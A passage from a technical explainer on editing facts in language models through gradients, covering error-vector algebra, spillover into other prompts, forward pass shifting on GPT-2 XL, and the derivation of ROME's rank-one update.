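| One token has all of it | 50% |
| One token has 80%, very many tokens share the rest | 61% |
| Ten tokens have equal shares | 91% |
| A hundred tokens have equal shares | 99% |

So the claim is reasonable when the probability is spread over many competing tokens, but not when one old answer holds most of it. This complicates fact editing, because the old answer does hold most of the probability when a model has learned a fact well. If the old answer is "Barcelona" and the target is "Paris", the gradient update pushes against "Barcelona" about as strongly as it pushes toward "Paris".

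Real token vectors aren't perpendicular, and similarity between tokens reduces the share of the gradient that lies along the target's vector. If the vectors for "Paris" and "Barcelona" had a cosine of 0.6 and "Barcelona" held all the remaining probability, only 20% of the gradient's squared length would lie along the vector for "Paris", because what the two vectors share would mostly cancel. Katz and colleagues expect similarity between related tokens to make the target's last place in the logit-lens ranking more pronounced. The formula seems to imply the opposite, at least when the similar token is a strong competitor, because that token's positive term offsets part of the target's negative one.

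Similarity also affects where the lens ranks tokens with almost no probability. When Katz and colleagues edited GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the lens ranked "Paris" last at most layers, but at some points it ranked "Macron" last. The coefficient of "Macron" in the error vector is positive, so its last-place rank must come from either its vector's similarity to that of "Paris" or changes to the gradient as it passed back through the layers.

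### Different targets for the same prompt

It helps to hold the prompt fixed and vary the target. Write $g_t$ for the gradient at the top of the network when the target is $t$, and $m = \sum_j p_j u_j$ for the probability-weighted mean of all the token vectors, this time including the target's. Then

$$g_t = m - u_t, \qquad g_s - g_t = u_t - u_s, \qquad \sum_t p_t\,g_t = 0$$

The difference between the gradients for two targets is the difference between their token vectors, whatever the probabilities are. The average of the gradients for all possible targets, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is zero. Training a model on answers drawn from its own predictions would therefore produce an average update of zero.

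The zero average explains why likely tokens have small gradients. A likely token pulls the mean $m$ close to its own vector, while unlikely tokens barely affect the mean and usually lie further from it.

Suppose that the vocabulary had only three tokens, with probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$:

| Target | Probability | Error vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.7 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 |
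| Madrid | 0.2 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | 1.07 |
| Paris | 0.1 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 1.16 |

The error vectors sum to zero when each is weighted by its token's probability. The error vector for "Paris" is three times as long as the one for "Barcelona".

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove how far the length can depart from $1-p_t$. In a vocabulary of $N$ tokens,

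$$\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\,(1-p_t) \;\le\; \lVert p-e_t\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_t)$$

The error vector is shortest when all competitors are equally likely, and longest when one competitor has all the remaining probability. For a vocabulary of realistic size, the minimum length is almost exactly $1-p_t$, so the way the remaining probability is divided among competitors can increase the length by at most about 41%.

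These limits also make the error vector's length level off as the target's probability approaches zero. Targets at 0.001 and 0.00001 have error vectors of almost the same length if the competitors are the same. Most counterfactual edits are in this range, so the starting probability hardly affects the size of their first gradient.

### What earlier layers change

At a lower layer, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed Jacobian $J_\ell^\top$ from the previous section. This matrix does not depend on the target, so the gradient keeps the factor $1-p_t$ and the zero average at every layer. The key does not depend on the target either, so the zero average also holds for the full gradient of a feed-forward output matrix.

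The order of the gradients' lengths is less certain, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, the vectors for "Barcelona", "Madrid" and "Paris" might have the components 0, 1 and 0.2 along some direction in the stream. With the probabilities above, the mean is 0.22, so the gradient along this direction is 0.22 when the target is "Barcelona" and 0.02 when it is "Paris". If the later layers amplified this direction and suppressed the others, an earlier layer would receive a larger gradient for the likely token than for the unlikely one.

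Yang and colleagues claim a stronger result, that the gradient's length at every layer lies between two fixed multiples of $1-p_t$. The upper limit holds, but the lower one assumes that no layer maps a nonzero vector to zero, which is false for the unembedding. In GPT-2 Medium, its transpose maps vectors of 50,257 numbers to vectors of 1,024, so it must send many nonzero vectors to zero. An error vector need not be one of them, and the rule seems to work in practice. In an experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, Yang and colleagues found that the length of the gradient over all the weights was roughly proportional to $1-p_t$.

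### Log-probability or probability

The loss in these formulas is $-\log p_t$. One could also try to raise the probability $p_t$ itself, and the two gradients differ by a single factor:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t\,\nabla \log p_t$$

The size of the gradient of probability is therefore roughly proportional to $p_t(1-p_t)$. It is close to zero when the target is either very unlikely or nearly certain. For a target with probability 0.001, it is a thousand times smaller than the gradient of log-probability. In the three-token example, the order of the gradient lengths reverses, to 0.26 for "Barcelona", 0.21 for "Madrid" and 0.12 for "Paris".

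For a single target token, the two gradients point in the same direction, so an editor could compensate for the difference in size with a larger step. An edit that rescales its step to a fixed size is unaffected by this difference. Which gradient is used matters more when one update combines several tokens, because it determines how much each token counts.

### Why repeated steps slow down

As the target token becomes more likely, $1-p_t$ shrinks, and so does each further gradient step. In a toy model with two tokens, the new answer and the old one, we can choose the step size so that each step raises the new answer's score relative to the old one's by $1-p_t$.

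| Starting probability of the new answer | Steps until it is above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 8 |
| 0.00001 | 13 |

The probability of the new answer rises from 0.001 to 0.9 in 17 steps but takes more than a hundred to reach 0.99. The last few percentage points are the slowest because almost no error is left to correct.

The table also shows a problem for single-step edits: a step size just large enough to insert one fact can be too small for another, even when their gradients are nearly the same size. The first step is almost equally large whether the target token starts at a probability of 0.001 or 0.00001, but the less likely token needs a much larger change in score. The change needed grows with $-\log p_t$, while the size of the gradient has already levelled off.

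### When likely and unlikely tokens share an update

Yang and colleagues studied how the difference in gradient size affects an update that combines many tokens. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and a rule scores them. The update should raise the probability of tokens in answers that score above the group's average and lower it for tokens in the others. Their questions were logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

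In one experiment, tokens were grouped by the probability the model had given them. An update that used only the tokens below 0.25 changed the model's probabilities in almost the same pattern as an update that used all the tokens. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more under the update that used only tokens below 0.25 than under one that used only tokens above 0.75. Under the update that used all the tokens, slightly less than half of the tokens above 0.75 that should have become more likely did.

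They then reduced the influence of unlikely tokens in two ways. The first multiplies each token's weight in the update by $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ a token with probability near zero counts for 70% as much as one with probability near one. The second runs two updates, first on tokens with probability below 0.5 and then on the rest. On the puzzles with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the reweighting improved performance over ordinary GRPO by 35.9%, the two-part update by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. On mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, each method alone raised the average score by only about one point.

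The order of the two-part update was crucial. When Yang and colleagues trained on the likely tokens first, the result was worse than ordinary GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. Presumably the second update overwrote the first one's changes.

When a factual edit has one target token, its update contains no gradients from likely tokens for the target's gradient to outweigh. But the edit should leave likely answers on other prompts unchanged, and these experiments show that gradients from unlikely tokens can shift likely predictions as a side effect. The tokens came from the same batch of puzzles, though, so this is evidence about spillover between related texts.

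### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for this kind of spillover. Let a model take one small gradient step on a prompt $x$ with target $t$. For another prompt $x'$, the log-probabilities of all tokens change by about

$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,(p(x)-e_t)$$

The rightmost factor is the error vector at the trained prompt. The matrix $K$ converts this error into changes in the token scores at $x'$, and measures how similarly the two prompts' scores depend on the weights. The matrix $A$ depends only on the predictions at $x'$ and converts the score changes into changes in log-probability.

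For an edit to a single feed-forward output matrix, $K$ takes a simple form. Counting only the final position of each prompt, and again leaving out the final rescaling step,

$$K(x',x) = (k^\top k')\;U J' J^\top U^\top$$

where $k$ and $k'$ are the keys of the two prompts at that layer, and $J$ and $J'$ their Jacobians. This carries the earlier formula for the shift through to the token scores. The target's probability at the edited prompt affects spillover only through the error vector, and has no effect on how similar the keys are.

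Ren and Sutherland show the effect on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Training a small network on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because many 9s look like 4s. Computing $K$ for a large language model takes a lot of computation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, applies it only to the first token of the response and approximates $K$ to avoid running out of memory.

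The formula also applies to steps that make a token less likely. An editor may want such a step in order to remove an old answer. The next table goes back to the three-token example and applies one step directly to the scores, with a step size of 1:

| Token | Before | "Paris" up | "Paris" down | "Barcelona" down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Madrid | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
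| Paris | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Raising the probability of "Paris" takes probability from "Barcelona", while "Madrid" gains slightly. Lowering it also lowers "Madrid", and the probability they lose goes to "Barcelona". This happens because the downward step raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most and its lead over the rest grows.

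Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that when a step pushes a token down, that token always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. The effect is strongest when the token is already unlikely. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and they use the effect to explain why even the preferred answers become less likely if this training runs for too long. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, also uses steps that push tokens down. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences in reinforcement learning.

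The last column of the table matters most for fact editing. Suppressing "Barcelona" raises "Madrid" more than "Paris", so an editor who only pushes down the old answer will tend to produce the model's second most likely answer. The ordinary gradient for "Paris" avoids this because it always raises the target's score more than any other token's, at least when the step acts directly on the scores.

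### Spillover into unrelated prompts

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether unlikely answers spill over more, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They tested the effects of ordinary training on a single new text. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated most of the 1,320 short texts they used, each of which ends in one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts range from true facts to fantastical stories and randomly shuffled words. In one, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

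For each text, Sun and colleagues put it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples, alongside ordinary training data. They then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". The priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over these openings:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average of } \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}$$

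After the text about joy, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker but still present on openings about a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training, including the length of the text, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The probability of the keyword in its text predicted priming best. Priming occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, with very little above that. The pattern held for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and for the smaller open models Gemma-2b and Llama-7b. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough for it to appear.

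A ratio like $S_{\text{prime}}$ has more room to grow for rare words, which could have produced the correlation by itself. But the pattern remained when Sun and colleagues plotted each keyword separately. All 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same test openings and starting model, so the probability before training is the same for all of them and only the text differs.

The size of a single gradient can't explain the threshold, because $1-p_t$ is 0.99 for a keyword at 0.01 and 0.9999 for one at 0.0001. The total change over many steps is a better candidate, since a less likely keyword's probability has further to rise. To examine this explanation, Sun and colleagues compared the keyword's rise in the training text with its rise in the unrelated openings over the first five gradient steps. The two rises were correlated in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma-2b or Llama-7b. They say that the mechanism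 is still unknown.

To test whether the keyword's probability is a cause of priming, they had Gemini rewrite the 48 texts that primed most so that related words lead up to the keyword. For example, the rewritten version of a text about the colour of a ripe banana mentions a "bright red-orange color" before calling it vermilion. This made the keyword much more likely in its context, and the priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The models still learned the original statement.

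Choosing the worst cases makes some improvement likely by chance, and a rewrite changes other probabilities besides the keyword's. But rewording and rearranging the text reduced priming less, as did spelling out its consequences. The keyword's probability is therefore a plausible cause, though not the only possible one.

Their other remedy changes the weight update instead of the text, by undoing the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96%, while the model largely retained the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Gemma-2b and Llama-7b gave similar results. Undoing the largest 4% had only a mild effect. Keeping only the largest 15% preserved both the learning and the priming, so the largest changes are enough to learn the text but apparently not necessary.

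This is encouraging for gradient edits because it suggests that much of the spillover can be removed without losing the new answer. But Sun and colleagues trained the models with Adam for many steps on whole texts, so the largest weight changes may not match the largest entries of a raw gradient. They also left tests on dedicated editing methods, including ROME, to future work.

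## Adding the gradient itself to the weights

A raw gradient edit multiplies the gradient for one prompt by a step size and applies the result to the weights, with no other correction. The argument that this inserts a fact has four premises:

1. The gradient of a feed-forward output matrix is an upstream gradient times the prompt's key.
2. The upstream gradient favours the target token.
3. Applying the gradient makes the target more likely after the edited prompt.
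4. Making the target more likely after that prompt inserts the fact.

The outer-product form is exact, although a prompt of several tokens has one outer product per token. The claim that the upstream gradient favours the target is exact only at the top of the network, again ignoring the final rescaling step. In lower layers it is an empirical pattern with exceptions. A raw gradient edit doesn't depend on this pattern, because a small step against the gradient lowers the loss whether or not the gradient can be read as tokens. The pattern matters when replacing the gradient with something simpler.

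The claim about the target's probability holds for small steps, but the formula for the shift in the layer's output holds for steps of any size. As derived earlier, the edit moves the output at the edited prompt by exactly $\eta\lVert k\rVert^2 d$, where $d = -\delta$ is the direction of the shift and we count a single token position. The approximation comes in estimating how that shift affects the rest of the network. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the effect of a gradient step on a model's predictions from a Taylor expansion. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the terms left over grow with the square of the step size, so doubling the step doubles the predicted change but can quadruple the error.

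A very large step can fail even at the edited prompt. When the added vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, the top-ranked token is the one whose unembedding vector has the largest dot product with $d$. This is usually the target, but a similar token with a longer unembedding vector could rank above it.

Researchers dispute the last premise. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that edited models can return to the old answer in certain contexts, and the algebra gives a reason to expect this. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keys to Robust Edits* that locate-and-edit methods leave the old knowledge in place and add a patch that counteracts it. A raw gradient edit does the same. After the Messi edit, the layer still returns its old vector, plus a new one that favours "Paris", so the model can answer "Barcelona" again on a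 prompt where the new vector is weaker.

### How the edit spreads to other prompts

On another prompt, with the key $k'$, the layer's output moves in the same direction, by $\eta\,(k^\top k')\,d$. As a share of the full shift at the edited prompt, that is

$$\rho = \frac{k^\top k'}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

In a small example, each key has two entries. The edited prompt has the key (2, 1), a paraphrase has (1, 1), and a neighbour, such as a question about another Barcelona player's club, has (2, −1). A step size of 1/5 moves the output at the edited prompt by exactly $d$.

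| Prompt | Key | Dot product with the edited key | Share of the full shift | Cosine with the edited key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Neighbour | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The edit moves both the paraphrase and the neighbour by 0.6 of the full shift, although only the paraphrase should change. The paraphrase moves because its key has nearly the same direction as the edited key. The neighbour's key is less closely aligned with the edited key, but it moves as much because its key is longer, and a dot product depends on length as well as direction.

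Adjusting the step size can't fix this. Suppose that the later layers pass the shift on proportionally, and that the old answer's score leads by the same margin on all three prompts. A step just large enough to change the edited prompt's answer doesn't change the other two answers. Once the step is more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times that minimum, both change. Separating the two prompts requires replacing $k^\top$ with another row vector, which is the idea behind ROME's formula.

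Taking more steps doesn't help either. In general, the similarity between two examples can change as a network trains, although *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that it stayed fairly stable on handwritten digits. When an editor changes only one output matrix, the keys can't change at all, because the layer computes $k$ before it applies $W_{\text{out}}$. Counting only the final token, the sum of any number of plain gradient steps is therefore

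$$\Delta W_{\text{out}} = \Big(\sum_s \eta_s\,d_s\Big)\,k^\top$$

The direction of the shift may change from step to step, but the paraphrase and the neighbour still receive 0.6 of the shift. This result doesn't hold for Adam, because Adam rescales each entry of the matrix separately.

### How similar keys are in real models

The outcome now depends on whether paraphrases have larger dot products with the edited key than neighbours do. The closest measurements come from Yan and colleagues, who compared keys in LLaMA-2 at the last token of the subject. They used a whitened similarity, $k'^\top C^{-1} k$, where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over Wikipedia text. This similarity replaces the dot product in ROME's edits and discounts directions that are common in ordinary text.

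Replacing the subject with another name for it, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally brought the key's similarity to the original below 0.4, on a scale where the original key scores 1. Some keys were no more similar to the original than a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt lowered the similarity less, to between 0.2 and 0.9.

Yan and colleagues also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with keys similar to a subject's. For Michael Jordan, the closest was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe". Because this was a search for the worst case in a large amount of text, it shows that such overlaps exist, but not how often an edit would encounter one.

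These figures apply only indirectly to raw gradient edits. A plain dot product gives full weight to the directions that most text shares, which probably makes unrelated prompts overlap more.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) found overlap between the keys of different facts in every layer of every model it studied. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between Vladimir Mayakovsky, a poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident, was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. Their names are spelled alike at the beginning and end, which may explain the overlap better than the paper's observation that both men were native Russian speakers, because the first layer has had little chance to combine tokens. Either way, an edit to one man in that layer would affect the other almost as strongly.

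### Forward pass shifting

If the upstream gradient mostly amounts to the target's unembedding vector, one could skip the backward pass and use that vector directly. Katz and colleagues call this forward pass shifting. It has five steps:

1. Choose a feed-forward layer to edit.
2. Run the model forward once on the prompt.
3. Record the key $k$ at the prompt's last token in that layer.
4. Look up the target's vector $u_t$ in the unembedding.
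5. Update the output matrix: $W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow W_{\text{out}} + \eta\,u_t\,k^\top$.

At the top of the network, the true gradient step would move the stream along $(1-p_t)(u_t-\bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the average vector of the competing tokens. Forward pass shifting drops the factor $1-p_t$, so a second application is as large as the first. It also drops $\bar u$, so no term specifically lowers the score of "Barcelona", and any component that all token vectors share is added to the stream instead of cancelling. The method doesn't account for what later layers do to the vector, and it uses only the last token. Leaving out the other tokens probably matters little in the upper layers, because few blocks remain in which attention can carry changes from one position to another.

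*MicroLens* (2026) gives some reason to think that ignoring the later layers is not the most serious of these shortcuts. Its experiments change a model's internal vectors while the model runs, not its weights. In one, the prompt contains worked examples of countries and capitals, followed by a question about France. Pushing the last token's vector along the unembedding vector for "Tokyo" made the model answer "Tokyo" from early layers onwards, whereas pushing it along a direction that accounts for the average effect of the later layers did not. This may be because the residual stream carries a large push straight to the output, while sensitivities measured by derivatives hold only for small changes.

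### The test on GPT-2 XL

Katz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time. They edited layer 35 of 48 with a step size of 0.24, and an answer counted only if it was the top-ranked token. Perplexity in the table is measured on Wikipedia text, and lower perplexity is better. The other figures are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Perplexity |
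|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.21 | 93.56 |
| Forward pass shifting, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.55 | 6.02 | 93.66 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.59 | 103.42 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.37 | 7.46 | 10.12 | 199.84 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.91 | 137.38 |

An edit that takes only one forward pass and one outer product almost always changes the model's answer. The edited model gives the new answer on about 40% of paraphrases, compared with nearly 75% for ROME.

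Forward pass shifting lowered specificity from 11.21% to 6.02%. The unedited model had few correct answers to lose, so this small drop in percentage points is a net loss of 46% of them. The net loss was 50% for fine-tuning the same layer and 3% for ROME. Katz and colleagues suggest that similar prompts share activation patterns with the edited one, as the dot-product rule would predict.

Fine-tuning layer 35 gives almost the same results as forward pass shifting. The spread across records implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for each generalisation figure, so fine-tuning's 4.6-point lead is probably real, but it is small compared with ROME's 30-point lead. Fine-tuning and forward pass shifting have indistinguishable specificity scores. Fine-tuning uses the real gradient and is similarly weak, so forward pass shifting's weakness doesn't seem to come from its approximation.

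However, this fine-tuning uses repeated Adam steps rather than a single raw gradient step. Katz and colleagues took the code from earlier editing work. By the argument above, repetition alone shouldn't matter much, but using Adam could.

ROME's advantage is harder to interpret because ROME differs from the other edits in several ways. It corrects the gradient's key, but it also edits a layer nearer the middle of the network and takes its key at the last token of the subject instead of the last token of the prompt. The choice of token alone could make a large difference. Attention only carries information forward, so the key at "Messi" is identical in every prompt that begins "Lionel Messi", and an edit there applies in full to all such paraphrases. It also applies in full to questions about his birthplace that begin the same way, so the later layers have to distinguish these from the paraphrases.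 The key at the prompt's last token, "for", depends on how the prompt is worded.

The choice of layer clearly matters too. Fine-tuning layer 0 left most of the correct answers about neighbours intact, but the edit carried over to only 7.46% of the paraphrases. Keys alone don't easily explain this, because in the early layers the gradient is largest at the subject's tokens, which the paraphrases usually share, so one would expect the edit to work on them too. Perhaps the 47 blocks after layer 0 make the edit's effect depend on the rest of the wording.

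No one seems to have published a replication of forward pass shifting on a newer model. Two of its inventors, Katz and Wolf, later worked on attention layers, using an intervention that changes the forward pass but not the weights. The results for fine-tuning may not carry over to newer work either, because *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor record to flawed implementations and reports success with up to 100,000 edits.

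### Choosing the step size

How large a step does an edit need? For forward pass shifting there is a simple answer if the layer's output goes straight to the token scores. The edit raises the score of each token $j$ by $\eta\lVert k\rVert^2\,u_j^\top u_t$. If the leading competitor is $c$, the target overtakes it once $\eta$ exceeds

$$\eta_{\min} = \frac{z_c - z_t}{\lVert k\rVert^2\;u_t^\top(u_t-u_c)}$$

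The edit needs a larger step when the old answer leads the target by more, when the key is shorter, or when the old answer's vector resembles the target's.

Katz and colleagues looked for this minimum by trial on 50 CounterFact prompts. They compared forward pass shifting with one plain gradient step and one Adam step, editing one layer of GPT-2 XL at a time. The minimum varied less for forward pass shifting than for a plain gradient step, probably because upstream gradients differ a lot in length from prompt to prompt, while unembedding vectors are more uniform. The factor $1-p_t$ can't explain the difference, because it is close to 1 for nearly all counterfactual targets.

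At the minimum step, forward pass shifting damaged perplexity less than either kind of gradient step in the earlier layers, and all three did the same damage in the later layers. This is the most direct comparison between forward pass shifting and a true raw gradient edit, and it again gives no sign that the approximation makes things worse. However, it does not cover paraphrases or neighbours.

The main test covered step sizes from 0.14 to 0.26 and used the combination of layer and step size that scored best on the benchmark itself, which may slightly overstate the method's performance. Because every fact gets the same step size, a step that succeeds on 99.4% of the prompts must be larger than necessary for most of them, and the excess affects neighbours in the same proportion as the rest of the step. Fitting the step to each fact would leave some neighbours unchanged, but the edits would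 probably also fail on some paraphrases.

### Damage to ordinary text

Forward pass shifting raised perplexity the least of any edit in the table. The increase on 100 Wikipedia sentences was 0.1, compared with about 10 for fine-tuning the same layer. Adam may explain the difference, since it changes many weights that a single outer product would barely change.

A few disastrous edits could explain why the averages for ROME and for fine-tuning layer 0 look much worse. ROME's average perplexity rose by 44 points, with a standard deviation of 786. About three of the 1,000 edits raising perplexity by 14,000 each, with no change from the rest, would produce the same result. A typical ROME edit may therefore be as harmless to ordinary text as a typical forward pass shift, but with a small risk of severely damaging the model.

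Perplexity is a poor test of whether an edit changed only the intended fact. Forward pass shifting left perplexity almost unchanged, but the model lost nearly half of its correct answers about neighbouring subjects. The dot-product rule is consistent with both results, since random sentences may have keys unlike the edited one, while questions about similar subjects have keys that resemble it.

Katz and colleagues also measured how varied the edited model's word pairs and triples were, because damaged models tend to repeat themselves. They treat a score below 620 as drastic degradation. Among methods scoring at least 620, forward pass shifting ties with ROME for the best efficacy. The cut-off excludes fine-tuning at layer 35, which scored 618.5, but a 1.5-point shortfall is a weak reason to rule out a method. Forward pass shifting scored 622.45, and the unedited model scored 626.94.

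### Answers of several tokens

If the new answer has more than one token, forward pass shifting uses only the first. To make the model say that Messi plays for New York, it would write the vector for "New" and rely on the model to continue with "York". But the model could instead continue with "Zealand" or "England". A scoring rule that checks only the targeted token would count all three answers as successes.

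One common form of fine-tuning has the same problem. *KLOD* (2026), which tests editing methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, distinguishes two versions of single-layer fine-tuning. FT-L computes the loss for the answer only at the last position of the prompt, while FT-M computes it for each token of the answer at that token's own prediction. *KLOD* also reports a stricter score, which counts an edit as successful only if every token of the answer ranks first when the model is given the correct earlier tokens.

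Forward pass shifting could take in the whole answer in the same way. One would run the model on the prompt followed by the answer, and add an outer product for each answer token, pairing its vector with the key at the position just before it:

$$\Delta W_{\text{out}} = \eta\,\big(u_{\text{New}}\,k_{\text{for}}^\top + u_{\text{York}}\,k_{\text{New}}^\top\big)$$

The dot-product rule then applies to both terms. If the keys at "for" and "New" overlap, the edit also promotes "York" at "for", which is too early. The second term would also favour "York" after "New" in other texts, including some about New Zealand.

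### Editing or output shifting

Katz and colleagues present forward pass shifting as a case study rather than a rival to existing methods, and they warn that their results might "obfuscate 'editing' and 'output shifting'". An edit can make a model produce the desired word without changing other outputs that should follow from the new fact. A benchmark that checks only for that word can't distinguish such an edit from one that changes those outputs too.

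This is a serious worry because the update writes the same vector, $u_t$, for every edit whose target is "Paris", whether the subject is a footballer, a museum or a company. Anything specific to Messi has to come from the key, which only determines which inputs make the model more likely to output "Paris". A true gradient varies more between edits, but near the top of the network it is still mostly a difference between token vectors.

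*MicroLens* similarly distinguishes changing a model's output from changing what it reasons from. One can push the last token towards "Tokyo", or replace France with Japan at the earlier position where the country appears and let the model work out the capital. Plain unembedding vectors did better for the push, while directions that account for later layers did better for the swap. Forward pass shifting uses an unembedding vector at the last token, so it corresponds to the push.

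For example, if the key for the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for a club in the country of" overlaps with the edited one, the edit pushes the answer towards "Paris", whereas a model that had learned the new fact would output "France".

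## Correcting the gradient before it is applied

In the example with two-entry keys, a raw gradient edit changed the layer's output equally for the paraphrase and the neighbour, because both had the same dot product with the edited key. The editing methods ROME and MEND keep the gradient's form, a column times a row, but replace both vectors.

### How ROME edits a fact

ROME stands for rank-one model editing. Meng and colleagues designed it to change one feed-forward output matrix, using the key at the last token of the subject. They chose this token and the layer with the help of causal tracing, which corrupts the subject with noise and looks for internal vectors whose restoration brings the right answer back. To change Messi's club to "Paris", ROME works in three steps:

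1. Run the model on several short random texts that each end in "Lionel Messi". Record the key at the last token of the name each time, and average the results to get $k^*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a vector $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token.
3. Solve for the weight change that makes the matrix return $v^*$ for $k^*$ while disturbing its outputs on ordinary text as little as possible.

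ROME uses random texts because a key depends on everything that comes before it. By default it uses twenty, half of them five tokens long and half ten, according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). On GPT-2 XL they helped only a little, raising the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity from 86.1 to 89.2.

The second step changes no weights. It adjusts a vector $z$, which stands in for the layer's output at the subject's last token, to minimise

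$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_z(\text{Paris}\mid x_j,\ \text{prompt}) \;+\; \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_z(\cdot\mid \text{Lionel Messi is a})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid \text{Lionel Messi is a})\big)$$

Here $x_j$ is one of the random texts, $p_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The first term is the usual loss. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise a vector that changes how the model completes "Lionel Messi is a". Without this penalty, a vector could make "Paris" likely by representing Messi as something other than a footballer.

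The penalty doesn't always work. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### Deriving the weight change

Write $r = v^* - Wk^*$ for the change that the layer's output needs at the edited key. As before, let $C$ be the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from ordinary text. A weight change $\Delta W$ alters the layer's output for a key $k$ by $\Delta W k$, and the average squared length of this alteration over ordinary text is

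$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top\big)$$

ROME minimises this quantity subject to $\Delta W k^* = r$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta W\,C = \Lambda\,k^{*\top} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta W = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

Multiplying by $k^*$ and using the constraint gives $\Lambda = r/(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*)$, so

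$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula slightly differently. They treat $W$ as the best least-squares fit to a set of stored keys and values, then look for the best fit that also maps the new key to its value. This requires $W$ to be optimal before the edit, which nobody can check directly because the stored facts are unknown. The derivation above avoids this assumption and needs only a sample of ordinary keys to estimate $C$. ROME uses 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text by default. The same $C$ works for every edit to that layer.

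### What the corrected key does

Another prompt, with the key $k'$, receives this share of the full shift:

$$\rho = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix, this equals the share from the raw gradient. A raw gradient edit therefore treats every direction in key space as equally common.

Suppose that in ordinary text the squares of a key's two entries average 4 and 1, and the entries are uncorrelated. Then $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, and the edited key $k^* = (2, 1)$ becomes $C^{-1}k^* = (0.5, 1)$.

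| Prompt | Key | Share from the raw gradient | Share from ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Neighbour | (2, −1) | 0.6 | 0 |

The neighbour agrees with the edited key in the first entry and disagrees in the second. Under the plain dot product, the agreement contributes 4 and the disagreement −1, so the neighbour still gets most of the edit. After the correction, they contribute 1 and −1, which cancel. Discounting the first entry makes sense because agreement in an entry that is large for most text is weak evidence that two prompts are about the same thing.

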